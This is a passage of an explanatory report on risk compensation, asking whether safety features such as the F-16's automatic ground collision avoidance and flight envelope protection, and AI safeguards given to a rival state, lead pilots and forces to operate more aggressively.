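# Risk compensation in military rivalry: whether safety features and AI safeguards make forces more aggressive

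## What is risk compensation, and why does it matter between military rivals?

Risk compensation is the tendency to use a system more dangerously once it has become safer. The idea comes from research on road safety. If better brakes lead drivers to go faster, the brakes improve safety less than they should. The same can happen in an armed force, except that pilots and commanders who take more risks when their equipment becomes safer also gain an advantage over an enemy.

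Fighter aircraft provide an example. Many F-16s carry software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control and pulls the aircraft up just before it would hit the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. But a pilot who has less to fear from the ground may also fly closer to it, and flying low helps an attacker hide from radar. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system, one of whom reported being more comfortable flying lower because of it. The study also reports that the system's backers had presented it to decision-makers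 as an improvement to combat ability as well as safety, because combat systems were often funded first. Auto GCAS may therefore make the pilots it protects harder to defeat, so it is not obvious that an enemy should welcome it.

### The offset

James Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, described risk compensation as the hypothesis that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. The offset is the share of the added safety that they use up. Suppose an aircraft fleet has ten crashes a year, and engineers expect a new device to prevent four of them if everyone flies as before. If crashes fall only to eight, bolder flying has cancelled half of the expected reduction, and the offset is 50%. If crashes stay at ten, the offset is 100%. If they rise to eleven, it is 125%, and the fleet would have had fewer crashes without the device.

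Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, put the same idea into a formula:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × engineering safety change

The engineering change is what would happen if nobody altered their behaviour, and f measures how people respond. The offset is −f, so an f of −0.5 is an offset of 50%. Evans found road measures across the whole scale. Compulsory seat belts had an offset close to zero, while at painted pedestrian crossings cars struck about twice as many people, relative to the number crossing, as at unpainted ones. Road users can hardly respond to a safety feature they do not know about, such as a beam inside a car door.

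Evans reasonably objected that the term "risk compensation" names a cause when the data often show only an outcome. Accidents can stay level after a safety device is introduced because people took more risks, but also because the device worked less well than its engineers expected, or because reckless people were the first to buy it. Accident figures alone therefore do not prove that anyone behaved differently.

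### Peltzman, Wilde and how their claims have fared

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with a study of the safety rules that the US government imposed on car makers in the 1960s. The rules required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", meaning speed and the other risks that get them to their destination sooner. Because a seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, the driver can choose to go faster or take more of these other risks.

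To test this, Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. He found no net saving of lives, because additional deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists fully offset the reduction among car occupants. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, was more cautious about behaviour, concluding that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

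Other economists soon disputed the size of the effect. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that the result was quite sensitive to reasonable changes in the statistical model, and estimated that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering gains were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

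Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. But they had no record of how fast anyone drove, so they inferred the trade from the missing safety gain, which is the kind of inference Evans warned about.

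In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, by Peltzman and Strong, Peltzman has since called his original study "a primitive piece of work" and said that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the magnitude. This is roughly right, but the field is less settled than he suggests. Winston and colleagues cite O'Neill and Williams, who hold that empirical studies have repeatedly refuted the hypothesis.

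The psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) made a much stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*. He argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. People act more boldly when they notice that risk has fallen below this target and take more care when it rises above it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If Wilde is right, bolder behavior will in the long run offset 100% of the safety benefit of any device that doesn't change the target.

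Some evidence is consistent with risk compensation. Traffic deaths dropped in Sweden and Iceland when each country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, though the change ought to have been dangerous. The "for" side of *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, attributes the drop to drivers being more cautious until they saw that the risk was lower than they had thought, after which the benefit faded. In a driving simulator, Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, found that some driver behaviours more than offset a change in the built-in risk.

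These results show that people respond to the risk they perceive, as Peltzman's theory also predicts, but not that the response always cancels the safety gain. Wilde's theory requires a full offset in the long run for every device of this kind, so one well-measured exception seriously damages it, and Evans considered that the seat-belt data excluded a full offset "beyond doubt". The traffic researcher Smeed, whom Evans quotes, argued more modestly in 1949 that drivers will nearly always have some tendency to use up a safety improvement, but that there is no reason for this to cancel the improvement exactly. Smeed's view is still the most defensible, and it means the offset has to be measured case by case.

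### Moral hazard is a different problem

Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else bears the harm, as when a drone operator flies carelessly because the taxpayer will pay for the wreck. Risk compensation is taking more risk because the harm has become less likely, though the same person still bears it. An F-16 pilot who flies lower with Auto GCAS still dies if the system fails. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states for risky technologies, makes the same distinction.

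Moral hazard and risk compensation call for different remedies. A government can reduce moral hazard by making decision-makers bear the losses from their decisions. This does not reduce risk compensation, because those decision-makers already bear the losses and have judged, perhaps correctly, that the bolder action is now worth the risk.

### Four ways a safety feature can strengthen a force

The simplest effect of safety features is that fewer aircraft and crews are lost. If a safety system keeps an F-16 from hitting a hillside, the aircraft is available the next morning, and so is a pilot who took years to train. This happens even if nobody flies any differently, so it isn't risk compensation.

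A safety feature can also lead commanders to widen the official limits of a system's operating envelope, the range of speeds, heights, manoeuvres, weather and tasks in which it may be or is used. An air force that trusts a collision avoidance system might lower the minimum height for training flights, or allow low flying at night. Some of this widening is risk compensation by an institution instead of an individual, because the command gives up part of the safety gain to allow riskier flying. But if engineers added a protective feature so that an aircraft could manoeuvre harder, the wider envelope was the purpose of the design and not a reaction to it.

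Individuals may also act more boldly within rules that have not changed. Pilots normally keep a safety margin, some distance from a limit in case of error, and a pilot who feels protected may reduce it. The test pilot who felt more comfortable flying lower is an example. This behavior is risk compensation in the strict sense, and it is hard for outsiders to see because no order or manual records it.

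Finally, a safety feature may lead a force to field a system it would otherwise not have used. An autonomous weapon that often attacks the wrong target is of little use, but a more reliable version may enter service in large numbers. The weapon then causes accidents where there were none before, even though each unit in service is safer than the prototype. Stafford and colleagues use "risk compensation" to include this, because the states in their model choose how dangerous a version of a technology to deploy. In the stricter sense, the term applies only to people who already use a system and begin to use it more dangerously.

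All four can raise a force's tempo, the rate at which it completes operations, such as sorties flown or targets struck per day. More surviving aircraft can fly more sorties, wider limits allow flights on nights when they were once barred, individuals work faster by skipping checks, and newly fielded machines add to the total. A rival's tempo can therefore rise even if its pilots do not compensate at all (an offset of zero), because it still keeps more of its aircraft and may field systems that it did not have before.

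### Why war differs from driving

Most of the road safety literature treats an offset as a disappointment, since the rules were supposed to save lives. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib, objects that this ignores the benefit to drivers, who save valuable time by driving more intensely. That benefit is usually a few minutes on the road, but in war the ability to use an aircraft more intensely may be the whole reason for having it.

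An imaginary squadron flies at 500 feet and loses two aircraft a year in crashes into the ground. A new device would cut the loss to one, but the pilots respond by flying at 300 feet, and the loss returns to two. The offset is 100%, so the accident record alone shows no benefit from the device. But the squadron now appears later on enemy radar and reaches more of its targets. The pilots may even be safer overall, if flying lower reduces the danger from missiles by more than it increases the danger of crashing.

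The other difference is that military performance matters only relative to an opponent's. A squadron that gets through more often does so at the expense of the people it attacks, whereas a commuter who arrives ten minutes early takes nothing from anyone else. The commuter also reaches a speed beyond which going faster hardly matters, but a force whose opponent keeps improving may never reach such a point. Offsets may therefore be larger in war than on the road, though this is uncertain because armed forces supervise their pilots far more closely than the police supervise drivers.

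### Private and shared accidents

How a rival should regard risk compensation depends on whom an accident harms. A private accident harms only the side that has it, as when a fighter crashes on a training flight. A shared accident also harms the rival or third parties. Stafford and colleagues give several past examples of shared accidents: pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories, American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks, and criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed. They also describe a possible future accident in which an AI adviser misreads intelligence, concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first.

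A private accident does the rival no harm and leaves it facing one fewer aircraft, so a device that prevents only private accidents just gives the rival a stronger opponent. When accidents are shared, the rival has a selfish reason to want the other side's equipment to be safe, but bolder use of that equipment can weaken this reason.

As a rough calculation, suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly probability of a shared accident by E if nobody changed their behaviour, and that the accident would do the rival harm H. If bolder behaviour offsets a fraction o of that cut, the rival gains (1 − o) × E × H a year, but it also suffers a loss P from facing a more effective force. At a full offset, the gain is zero and only the loss remains. P tends to grow with the offset, since bolder use is one source of the added effectiveness, but it is above zero even with no offset. It also depends on how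 hostile the two sides are. Stafford and colleagues observe that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

States do not consistently handle shared risks more carefully than private ones, even though the stakes are much higher. President Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to American commanders in Europe so that they could stop a Soviet invasion quickly. According to Stafford and colleagues, he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start an unintended nuclear war.

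Risk compensation need not prevent allies from selling each other safety features. Israel's air force will soon have Auto GCAS on its F-16s, under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, as NEWSru.co.il reported in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), and the United States has little reason to mind if Israeli pilots fly lower as a result. It would have more reason to mind if the buyer were a rival. AI makes the choice harder, because many of the accidents that people fear from military AI would harm both sides. A safeguard here is any feature, test or procedure meant to prevent an AI system from causing unintended harm. If one great power gave another a reliable way to stop an AI from mistaking a sensor fault for an attack, both would be less likely to enter a war by accident. But the recipient's commanders might then let the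 AI handle more targets, in worse conditions and with less time for a human to check. Would giving a rival AI safeguards lead its forces to operate in a wider range of conditions and at a faster tempo, and if so, which safeguards would do this least?

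## How do collision avoidance and flight envelope protection work on fighter aircraft?

Auto GCAS keeps a fighter from hitting the ground. Flight envelope protection blocks any command that would take the aircraft beyond its aerodynamic or structural limits, which keeps it from stalling, spinning or breaking up in a hard manoeuvre. Both can overrule the pilot, but Auto GCAS does so only in an emergency that many pilots will never face, while envelope protection operates in every hard turn.

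### From terrain map to recovery

Auto GCAS repeats five steps throughout a flight, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, a study by Niedober, Ho and colleagues of the engineers who developed the system. The software uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to locate the aircraft over a digital terrain map. It projects the aircraft's path, builds a profile of the terrain nearby, and compares the path with that profile. If the path meets the terrain, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g (so the pilot feels about five times their normal weight), and returns control once the danger has passed.

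Auto GCAS projects the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began at that moment. A fighter diving to drop a bomb is pointing at the ground, so software that merely extended its present course would interrupt every attack. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), a briefing by the NASA manager of the test project, divides the simulated recovery into a short delay before the aircraft responds, the roll and pull, and a climb. The simulation accounts for the aircraft's mass, the available thrust and whatever is hanging under the wings, since a heavily loaded jet climbs less readily.

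The software builds the terrain profile by scanning a patch of the map whose shape depends on how the aircraft is manoeuvring. It sorts the points in that patch into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band, which produces a worst-case, two-dimensional silhouette of the terrain. It then adds a buffer for errors and starts the recovery when the simulated escape would touch this silhouette.

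The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance software has only one escape manoeuvre, a pull-up, so it may act when a pilot could still have turned aside. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015), a doctoral dissertation, describes a NASA version for a small drone that could also escape by turning left or right. In 52 valid recoveries, the drone climbed without turning only twice. When the testers disabled the turns, the software repeatedly took over too early, which it had not done with all three escapes available. A single pull-up works well enough on fighters because they climb so steeply, but a transport aircraft might have to start climbing miles before a mountain.

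### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Under the first rule, the software may maneuver the aircraft only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse. It checks its data continually, and when it cannot rely on them, it should not intervene, even if the aircraft then crashes.

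The second rule protects the pilot's freedom to fight, which the US Air Force ranked above preventing crashes. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the service's magazine *Airman*, gives the official wording: the system must allow the pilot to fly low-level missions, attack ground targets, manoeuvre against other aircraft and fly in close formation.

A safety device that interrupts attacks will save few lives if pilots switch it off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reports that pilots quickly learned to ignore earlier warning systems or turn them off. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems before Auto GCAS without any change in its accident rate per flight hour.

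Auto GCAS seems to have kept to the second rule fairly well. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that on the last flight of the main test programme, a Lockheed engineer aboard saw dirt flying up from the desert floor but no unwanted recoveries. After the system entered service, a test squadron member told Jaros (*In the Seat With AGCAS*, 2016) that his unit had had three unwanted recoveries in 1,000 flying hours. Many early complaints concerned strafing, in which the pilot dives at a ground target and fires the gun. Coming in too slow and shallow, or too fast and steep, could trigger a recovery during the attack, but flying the prescribed profile would not.

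### How test pilots set the 1.5-second threshold

To avoid impeding pilots, the engineers had to find out how late a recovery must begin for pilots not to consider it premature. Earlier projects had tried to define this by height above the ground, but 500 feet is comfortable in level flight and may be too low to survive in a steep dive. The Auto GCAS team instead measured the time left before the standard recovery would no longer clear the ground.

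Between January and October 1997, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew an F-16 at terrain from different angles and speeds. Each pilot waited until reaching the limit of comfort, then pressed a switch that made the autopilot perform the same roll and pull every time, so that differences in flying technique did not affect the result. The pilots went lower in steps, continuing only if they had felt comfortable with the previous run, and rated their anxiety after each recovery. Suplisson reports that the boundary between a recovery that came too early and an acceptable one was 1.5 seconds.

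The 1.5 seconds are counted to the last moment at which a hard pull would still prevent a collision, and impact would come some time after that. Some accounts, including the one in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describe the figure as 1.5 seconds before impact, which makes the pilots sound more reckless than they were.

The threshold also explains why warnings kept failing. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to respond to a warning with a proper recovery, according to Niedober and colleagues. A useful warning must therefore sound at least two seconds before the last possible moment to start recovering, but pilots regard any warning more than 1.5 seconds before that moment as a nuisance. No warning can meet both conditions. An automatic recovery can start late enough to avoid being a nuisance because it doesn't have to wait for the pilot to react.

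Niedober and colleagues also hold that the 1.5-second threshold should be the same for all aircraft, since the calculation already includes how hard each one can pull. Suplisson says the threshold for transports, tankers and bombers is unknown until someone repeats the flight tests. That caution seems right, because the tests used only F-16s and F-16 pilots. Such a late and violent recovery would be an unacceptable risk in most civilian flying, and Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no near-term plans for the technology.

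### A worked example

Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 490 knots), with its wings already level. It loses 125 metres of height every second. In a 5 g pull, roughly 1 g goes to holding the aircraft up against gravity, which leaves about 4 g to bend its path. The path is then part of a circle with radius

r ≈ v² / 4g = 250² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,600 metres

and the height lost before the aircraft is level is

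r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 1,600 × 0.134 ≈ 210 metres.

An aircraft that starts to pull up at 210 metres therefore just misses the ground. It descends another 125 metres for each second of delay, so a pilot who wants a 1.5-second margin needs about 190 metres more and must start at 400 metres. At that height, the aircraft would hit the ground in 3.2 seconds if the pilot didn't pull up.

Auto GCAS acts later. Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the team designed it to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

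| Time in hand when the pull begins | Height at that moment | Lowest point of the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds (limit of pilots' comfort) | 400 m | 190 m |
| 0.8 seconds (earliest automatic recovery) | 310 m | 100 m |
| 0.25 seconds (latest automatic recovery) | 240 m | 30 m |
| None | 210 m | 0 m |

These figures don't include the time it takes to roll. The version that the US and Swedish air forces tested in 1998 rolled the aircraft at 180 degrees a second, so an upside-down aircraft would need about another second and 125 metres before it could start to pull up.

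The 1.5 seconds also limits how large a buffer the engineers can add for errors. The map may be slightly wrong, the aircraft may not be exactly where the software places it, and the real recovery may differ from the simulated one. A buffer against these errors makes the recovery start earlier. If it exceeded 1.5 seconds (190 metres in this dive), the software would start to take over from pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

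A pilot who flies as usual will start to pull up at 400 metres or higher and never reach the 310 metres at which Auto GCAS would first act. A pilot who left the pull-up to the system would hold the dive for another 0.7 to 1.25 seconds, which would bring the aircraft 175 to 310 metres closer to the target and 90 to 160 metres lower. But the pilot would give up control over when the attack ended and would depend completely on the map and the sensors. Few pilots are likely to find that attractive. It seems more likely that a pilot would still pull up by hand but, knowing that the system is there, accept lower or steeper attacks than before.

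### What the pilot can override

Fighter pilots insist on having the final say over their aircraft, and the first versions of Auto GCAS let them override it at any time. The team changed its mind about allowing this after testing. Skoog, who directed the 1998 flight tests, explains in his first-hand account, *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, that an override of only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, so a disoriented pilot who pushed the stick the wrong way for an instant could undo the whole recovery.

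The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw (turning the nose left or right) during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder than the software did, up to the aircraft's limits, and could cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. The first pilot saved by Auto GCAS in service pulled harder, reaching 7 g. In the example above, a 7 g pull would lose about 140 metres of altitude instead of 210.

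Pilots seem to have accepted this. In the surveys that Niedober and colleagues report, 80% of the engineers and 65% of the test pilots preferred automation that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The respondents had worked closely with the system, though, and ordinary squadron pilots might have answered differently.

### From bombing tests to the fleet

Auto GCAS began in 1984 as protection for test pilots in a US research programme. They were using a modified F-16 to test software that flew an especially dangerous kind of attack by itself, releasing unguided bombs from a curving 5 g manoeuvre at 200 feet. Engineers added an automatic recovery so that the pilots would survive a mistake. The first version assumed flat ground, and the team flew over dry lakebeds. In the early 1990s, while testing equipment for night attack and for supporting ground troops, engineers added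 a digital terrain map and got the recovery to work with a minimum height as low as 50 feet. Test pilots were therefore using the technology for low-altitude attack long before anyone proposed it for the whole fleet.

Auto GCAS saved its first aircraft in 1995, when an undetected fault made the automated bombing software roll an F-16 towards the ground from 500 feet. The system took over at 420 feet, and the aircraft descended to 290 feet before climbing. According to Suplisson, the pilot reacted half a second later than the system, and analysts calculated that with this delay the aircraft would have hit the ground, because its recovery path would have reached 185 feet below ground level. Auto GCAS had protected the pilot from an error by another automatic system. Engineers now guard against errors by AI controllers in a similar way, using a monitor that has itself been checked.

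By 1996 the US Air Force had no money left for the project, so the team looked abroad for partners and found Sweden. Swedish pilots routinely flew as low as 100 feet over mountains, and *Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports that they crashed into terrain at about twice the American rate. Sweden helped to pay for the 1997 tests that produced the 1.5-second threshold, and for tests in 1998 that covered the full range of flight conditions. The programme's Swedish motto translates as "You Can't Fly Any Lower". On one of the 1998 flights, the pilot flew about 200 feet above the ground at more than 500 knots, passing between hills and rolling upside down to follow the far side of ridges, without triggering an unwanted recovery.

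Fighters then went years without the technology. In 2003 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, ordered the armed forces to halve their accidents, and officials studying how to do so concluded that fighters could not meet the goal without automatic recovery. Skoog's project flew the final development tests in 2009 and 2010, with 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, and the Air Force began fitting the system to its newer F-16s in September 2014. The F-22 received a simpler version that pulls up at a preset altitude and uses no terrain map. Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule, according to Aviation Today. Sweden developed its own version for the Gripen and planned to field it in 2015.

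A related system is designed to prevent collisions between aircraft, which account for 24% of the F-16's operational losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The aircraft exchange signals through a pod that F-16s often carry on training flights, and their computers coordinate which way each should turn. Because the system needs the other aircraft's cooperation, it is useful for training but poses little threat to an enemy.

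### Crashes and saves

Flying into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. Among F-16s, F/A-18s and F-22s alone, the United States lost 23 pilots and 29 aircraft between 2000 and 2013 in crashes that Suplisson classes as preventable by Auto GCAS. The developers sorted past F-16 crashes of this kind into nine categories and recreated them in flight. They concluded that the system would have saved the pilot and aircraft in 98% of the crashes.

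The 13 pilots and 12 F-16s mentioned earlier are also the latest dated count, which NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December 2026 from Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. Galaor may have been repeating an old total, because Lockheed Martin's web page gives the same figures and parts of it still describe the 2019 fielding on the F-35 as a future event. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

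The total is close to what the Pentagon expected. A 2006 study forecast that Auto GCAS would save 11 pilots and 17 aircraft in the F-16 fleet between 2011 and 2025. The system entered service three years later than the study assumed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the engineers' estimates were about right.

The number of saves cannot show whether pilots became bolder. If they had started flying lower because of Auto GCAS, it would have had to save them more often, and some of those pilots might never have been in danger without it. The better measure is how many F-16s still hit the ground per flying hour, compared with how many would have if pilots had flown as before.

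In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from 17,000 feet and was travelling at 652 knots when the collision avoidance software took over at 8,760 feet. While unconscious, the student was not using the system to fly more boldly, and would very probably have died without it. In the first save, the pilot was conscious and making a steep strafing attack, so the protection might have influenced how the pilot flew.

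### New fleets in 2025 and 2026

The US Navy adopted automatic recovery late, partly because its warning system appeared to work. The system on its F/A-18s calculates two escape routes, sounds an alarm only when both are about to become unavailable, and indicates which way to roll. Suplisson reports that by 2014 it had six documented saves and that the Naval Safety Center had found a statistically significant fall in crashes into terrain. This suggests that warnings can prevent crashes, although they cannot help an unconscious pilot. The Navy decided at the time that automating the system was not worth the cost.

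The Navy has since changed its position. In October 2024 an EA-18G Growler, the electronic warfare version of the F/A-18, flew into terrain near Mount Rainier, killing its crew of two. The Navy now states in budget documents that Auto GCAS "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades" (Aviation Week, *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides*). Its plan includes a new software module for automatic terrain warning on jets that already carry the older system, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Another Aviation Week report says installation will now begin. Navy squadrons have also tested an automatic system on older Hornets over the Californian desert, and *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes it as ready for service.

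After one of Taiwan's F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, its air force wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster delivery of the automatic ground collision avoidance system. The United States released test software in July, but the work will finish at the end of 2028 instead of in 2026, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight computers, which engineers must convert before the new software can run. Israel has also ordered the system, as וואלה's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports, so two American partners facing serious military threats are now waiting for a system that has been publicly justified mainly on flight safety grounds.

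### Flight envelope protection and carefree handling

A pilot can lose an aircraft even far from the ground. If the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, grows too large, the wing stalls and the aircraft may spin. At high speed, pulling hard on the stick can overload the structure before the wing stalls. Pilots of older fighters had to avoid both dangers by feel and by glancing at their instruments, so they usually kept some distance from the limits.

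The F-16 changed this in the 1970s. Its stick sends electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. When the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computer commands the tightest turn the aircraft can safely make. It allows up to 9 g while the angle of attack is fairly low, reduces the permitted load as the angle increases, and is designed to keep the angle from exceeding about 25 degrees. When the aircraft carries heavy bombs, the pilot sets a switch for stricter limits.

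Engineers call the result carefree handling. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back, even while rolling, and the aircraft should stay under control and not break. Newer European fighters, including the Eurofighter Typhoon, the Rafale and the Gripen, also have it. The Soviet MiG-29 instead had a limiter that the pilot could override by pulling harder on the stick.

Carefree handling lets a pilot watch the enemy instead of a gauge, and it removes the need for a safety margin in hard turns. In an unprotected fighter with a 9 g limit, a pilot might stay at 7.5 g to avoid exceeding the limit by accident. At 250 metres per second, a level turn at 7.5 g has a radius of about 860 metres, and reversing direction takes 10.8 seconds. At 9 g the radius is about 710 metres, and the same turn takes 9 seconds. In a dogfight, the 1.8-second difference may decide who gets to shoot. The limiter makes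 the aircraft safer at any given level of aggressiveness, and the pilot uses that added safety to turn more tightly, as the designers hoped.

The same computers make a more agile airframe possible. Designers made the F-16 and the Typhoon unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds. If the computer did not correct the aircraft many times a second, a small disturbance would swing the nose further and further away. An unstable fighter can turn harder for its size and weight, but no human could fly one unaided.

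Comparing crash rates before and after envelope protection would therefore make little sense as a way to calculate how much of its safety benefit is lost to riskier flying, because nobody would fly these aircraft without the software, let alone pull full stick in them. Auto GCAS is different because the F-16 flew for decades without it, and pilots who have it can fly as they did before. But it originated in low-level bombing tests, which shows that an emergency system can also make bolder flying acceptable.

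The two systems depend on each other as well. A 5 g pull at low speed could stall the aircraft, so Auto GCAS accepts a gentler pull when 5 g is unavailable, down to about 2 g on the F-16. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, combine both kinds of protection in a single design. They use a control barrier function, a mathematical quantity that stays positive as long as the aircraft is safe. In its simplest form, with h as the height above the ground, such a rule would be

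rate of descent ≤ α × h

so the aircraft may descend quickly when it is high and must slow down as it gets lower. The constant α determines how late the rule takes effect. In the dive described earlier, an α of 0.3 per second would intervene at about 420 metres, before a pilot would normally pull, while an α of 0.5 would wait until 250 metres. Real aircraft need a more complicated rule, because moving the stick changes the rate of descent only gradually. Altunkaya and Ozkol adapt theirs to the flight conditions so that it does not interfere too early.

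### When limiters fail

The F-16's limiter works by moving the tail, which produces little force at very low airspeed. If a pilot climbs steeply until the aircraft has almost stopped, or rolls hard at low speed, the nose can rise past the limit. NASA engineers found this weakness in simulator studies in the 1970s. The aircraft may then settle into a deep stall, falling nearly flat with its nose stuck at a high angle, while the computer prevents the pilot from using the tail's full range of movement to recover. The F-16 therefore has a switch that overrides the limiter, which the pilot holds while rocking the nose up and down until the aircraft tips forward and starts to fly again.

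On 8 August 1993, one of the first production Gripens crashed during a display over central Stockholm, in front of a large crowd. The pilot ejected, and nobody on the ground died. The pilot had made large, quick stick movements, and the software had amplified them until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. Because the same surfaces also kept the unstable aircraft under control, they could not move any faster to correct its swings. The pilot's attempts to stop the swings took effect too late and made them larger. A Gripen prototype had crashed on landing in 1989 after a similar oscillation.

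Saab and the Swedish procurement agency had known that large, rapid stick movements could cause this, but they thought it so unlikely that they did not warn all the pilots. Saab later changed the software. A pilot taught to move the stick gently would probably never have discovered the fault, but carefree handling is supposed to make gentle inputs unnecessary.

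## Do pilots fly more aggressively when Auto GCAS protects them?

The designers of Auto GCAS intended pilots to keep flying as they had before, and designed the system on that assumption, according to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Researchers have mostly checked this by asking pilots. A few test pilots expected bolder flying or admitted to it, and operational pilots later began using part of the system's display in gunnery training. But none of these researchers measured how low pilots flew with and without the system.

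### Interviews with test pilots

Koltai and colleagues spent 18 months studying experimental test pilots who had worked on Auto GCAS. The 15 participants, 14 men and one woman, were aged 28 to 65 and had a median of 2.5 years' experience with the system. The pilots were too busy for the planned two-hour interviews, so they filled in an online questionnaire and then gave a shorter interview. The researchers also watched test missions from briefing to debriefing and went to pilots' conferences, meals and social events. They then searched their notes and transcripts for recurring themes, a method better at producing hypotheses than at testing them.

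Three of the 15 pilots commented that Auto GCAS would change flying, but the two versions of the paper differ on whose flying they meant. In one, Koltai and colleagues write that it would change "the way they fly", meaning the three pilots themselves. The other has "the way pilots fly", which is weaker evidence because it could be a prediction about colleagues. Both versions quote a pilot who said he had flown "lower more comfortably" because of the system, and both mention two participants who had worked with it long enough to see how other pilots' flying changed.

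Three out of 15 is a very rough figure, because even with a random sample of F-16 pilots, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The other 12 pilots did not necessarily disagree, since the three seem to have raised the point in open-ended answers. Flying low was also part of these pilots' job, and feeling comfortable at a low height during a test is different from choosing that height on an ordinary mission.

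Koltai and colleagues warned that a pilot who believed Auto GCAS "will always save them" might fly more aggressively and misuse it as a combat tool. They thought this plausible because fighter pilots try to turn every piece of equipment to their advantage, whatever its designers intended. They acknowledged that the participants had helped to develop the system and may have been biased in its favour, that the study had no comparison group to show cause and effect, and that the interviews took place before ordinary squadrons had the system.

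Some participants suggested that pilots in other countries might rely on Auto GCAS more than Americans do. They cited air forces that direct their pilots closely from the ground, as the Soviet Union did, and East Asian cultures that they considered more hierarchical. This would matter if a rival acquired the technology, but it is only speculation, because all 15 pilots were born in the United States and the researchers failed to recruit any foreign pilots.

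### Selling a safety system as a combat system

Some people in the US Air Force believed that crashing into the ground "weeds out the weak", so good pilots would not need protection. According to Koltai and colleagues, the backers of Auto GCAS therefore presented it as a combat improvement to the pilots who would fly with it, as well as to decision-makers to win funding. The test pilots were more inclined to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did.

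The backers may have meant only that the force would lose fewer jets and pilots, so this marketing doesn't show that anyone expected bolder flying. But it does make "misuse" an odd word for using the system in combat, because pilots who are told that new equipment will make them better at fighting have good reason to find out how.

### The dispute over the chevrons

The chevrons are two arrowheads on the head-up display, the transparent screen the pilot looks through. They appear at the left and right edges when the software detects a possible collision, and move towards each other as the danger grows. When they meet, the automatic pull-up begins.

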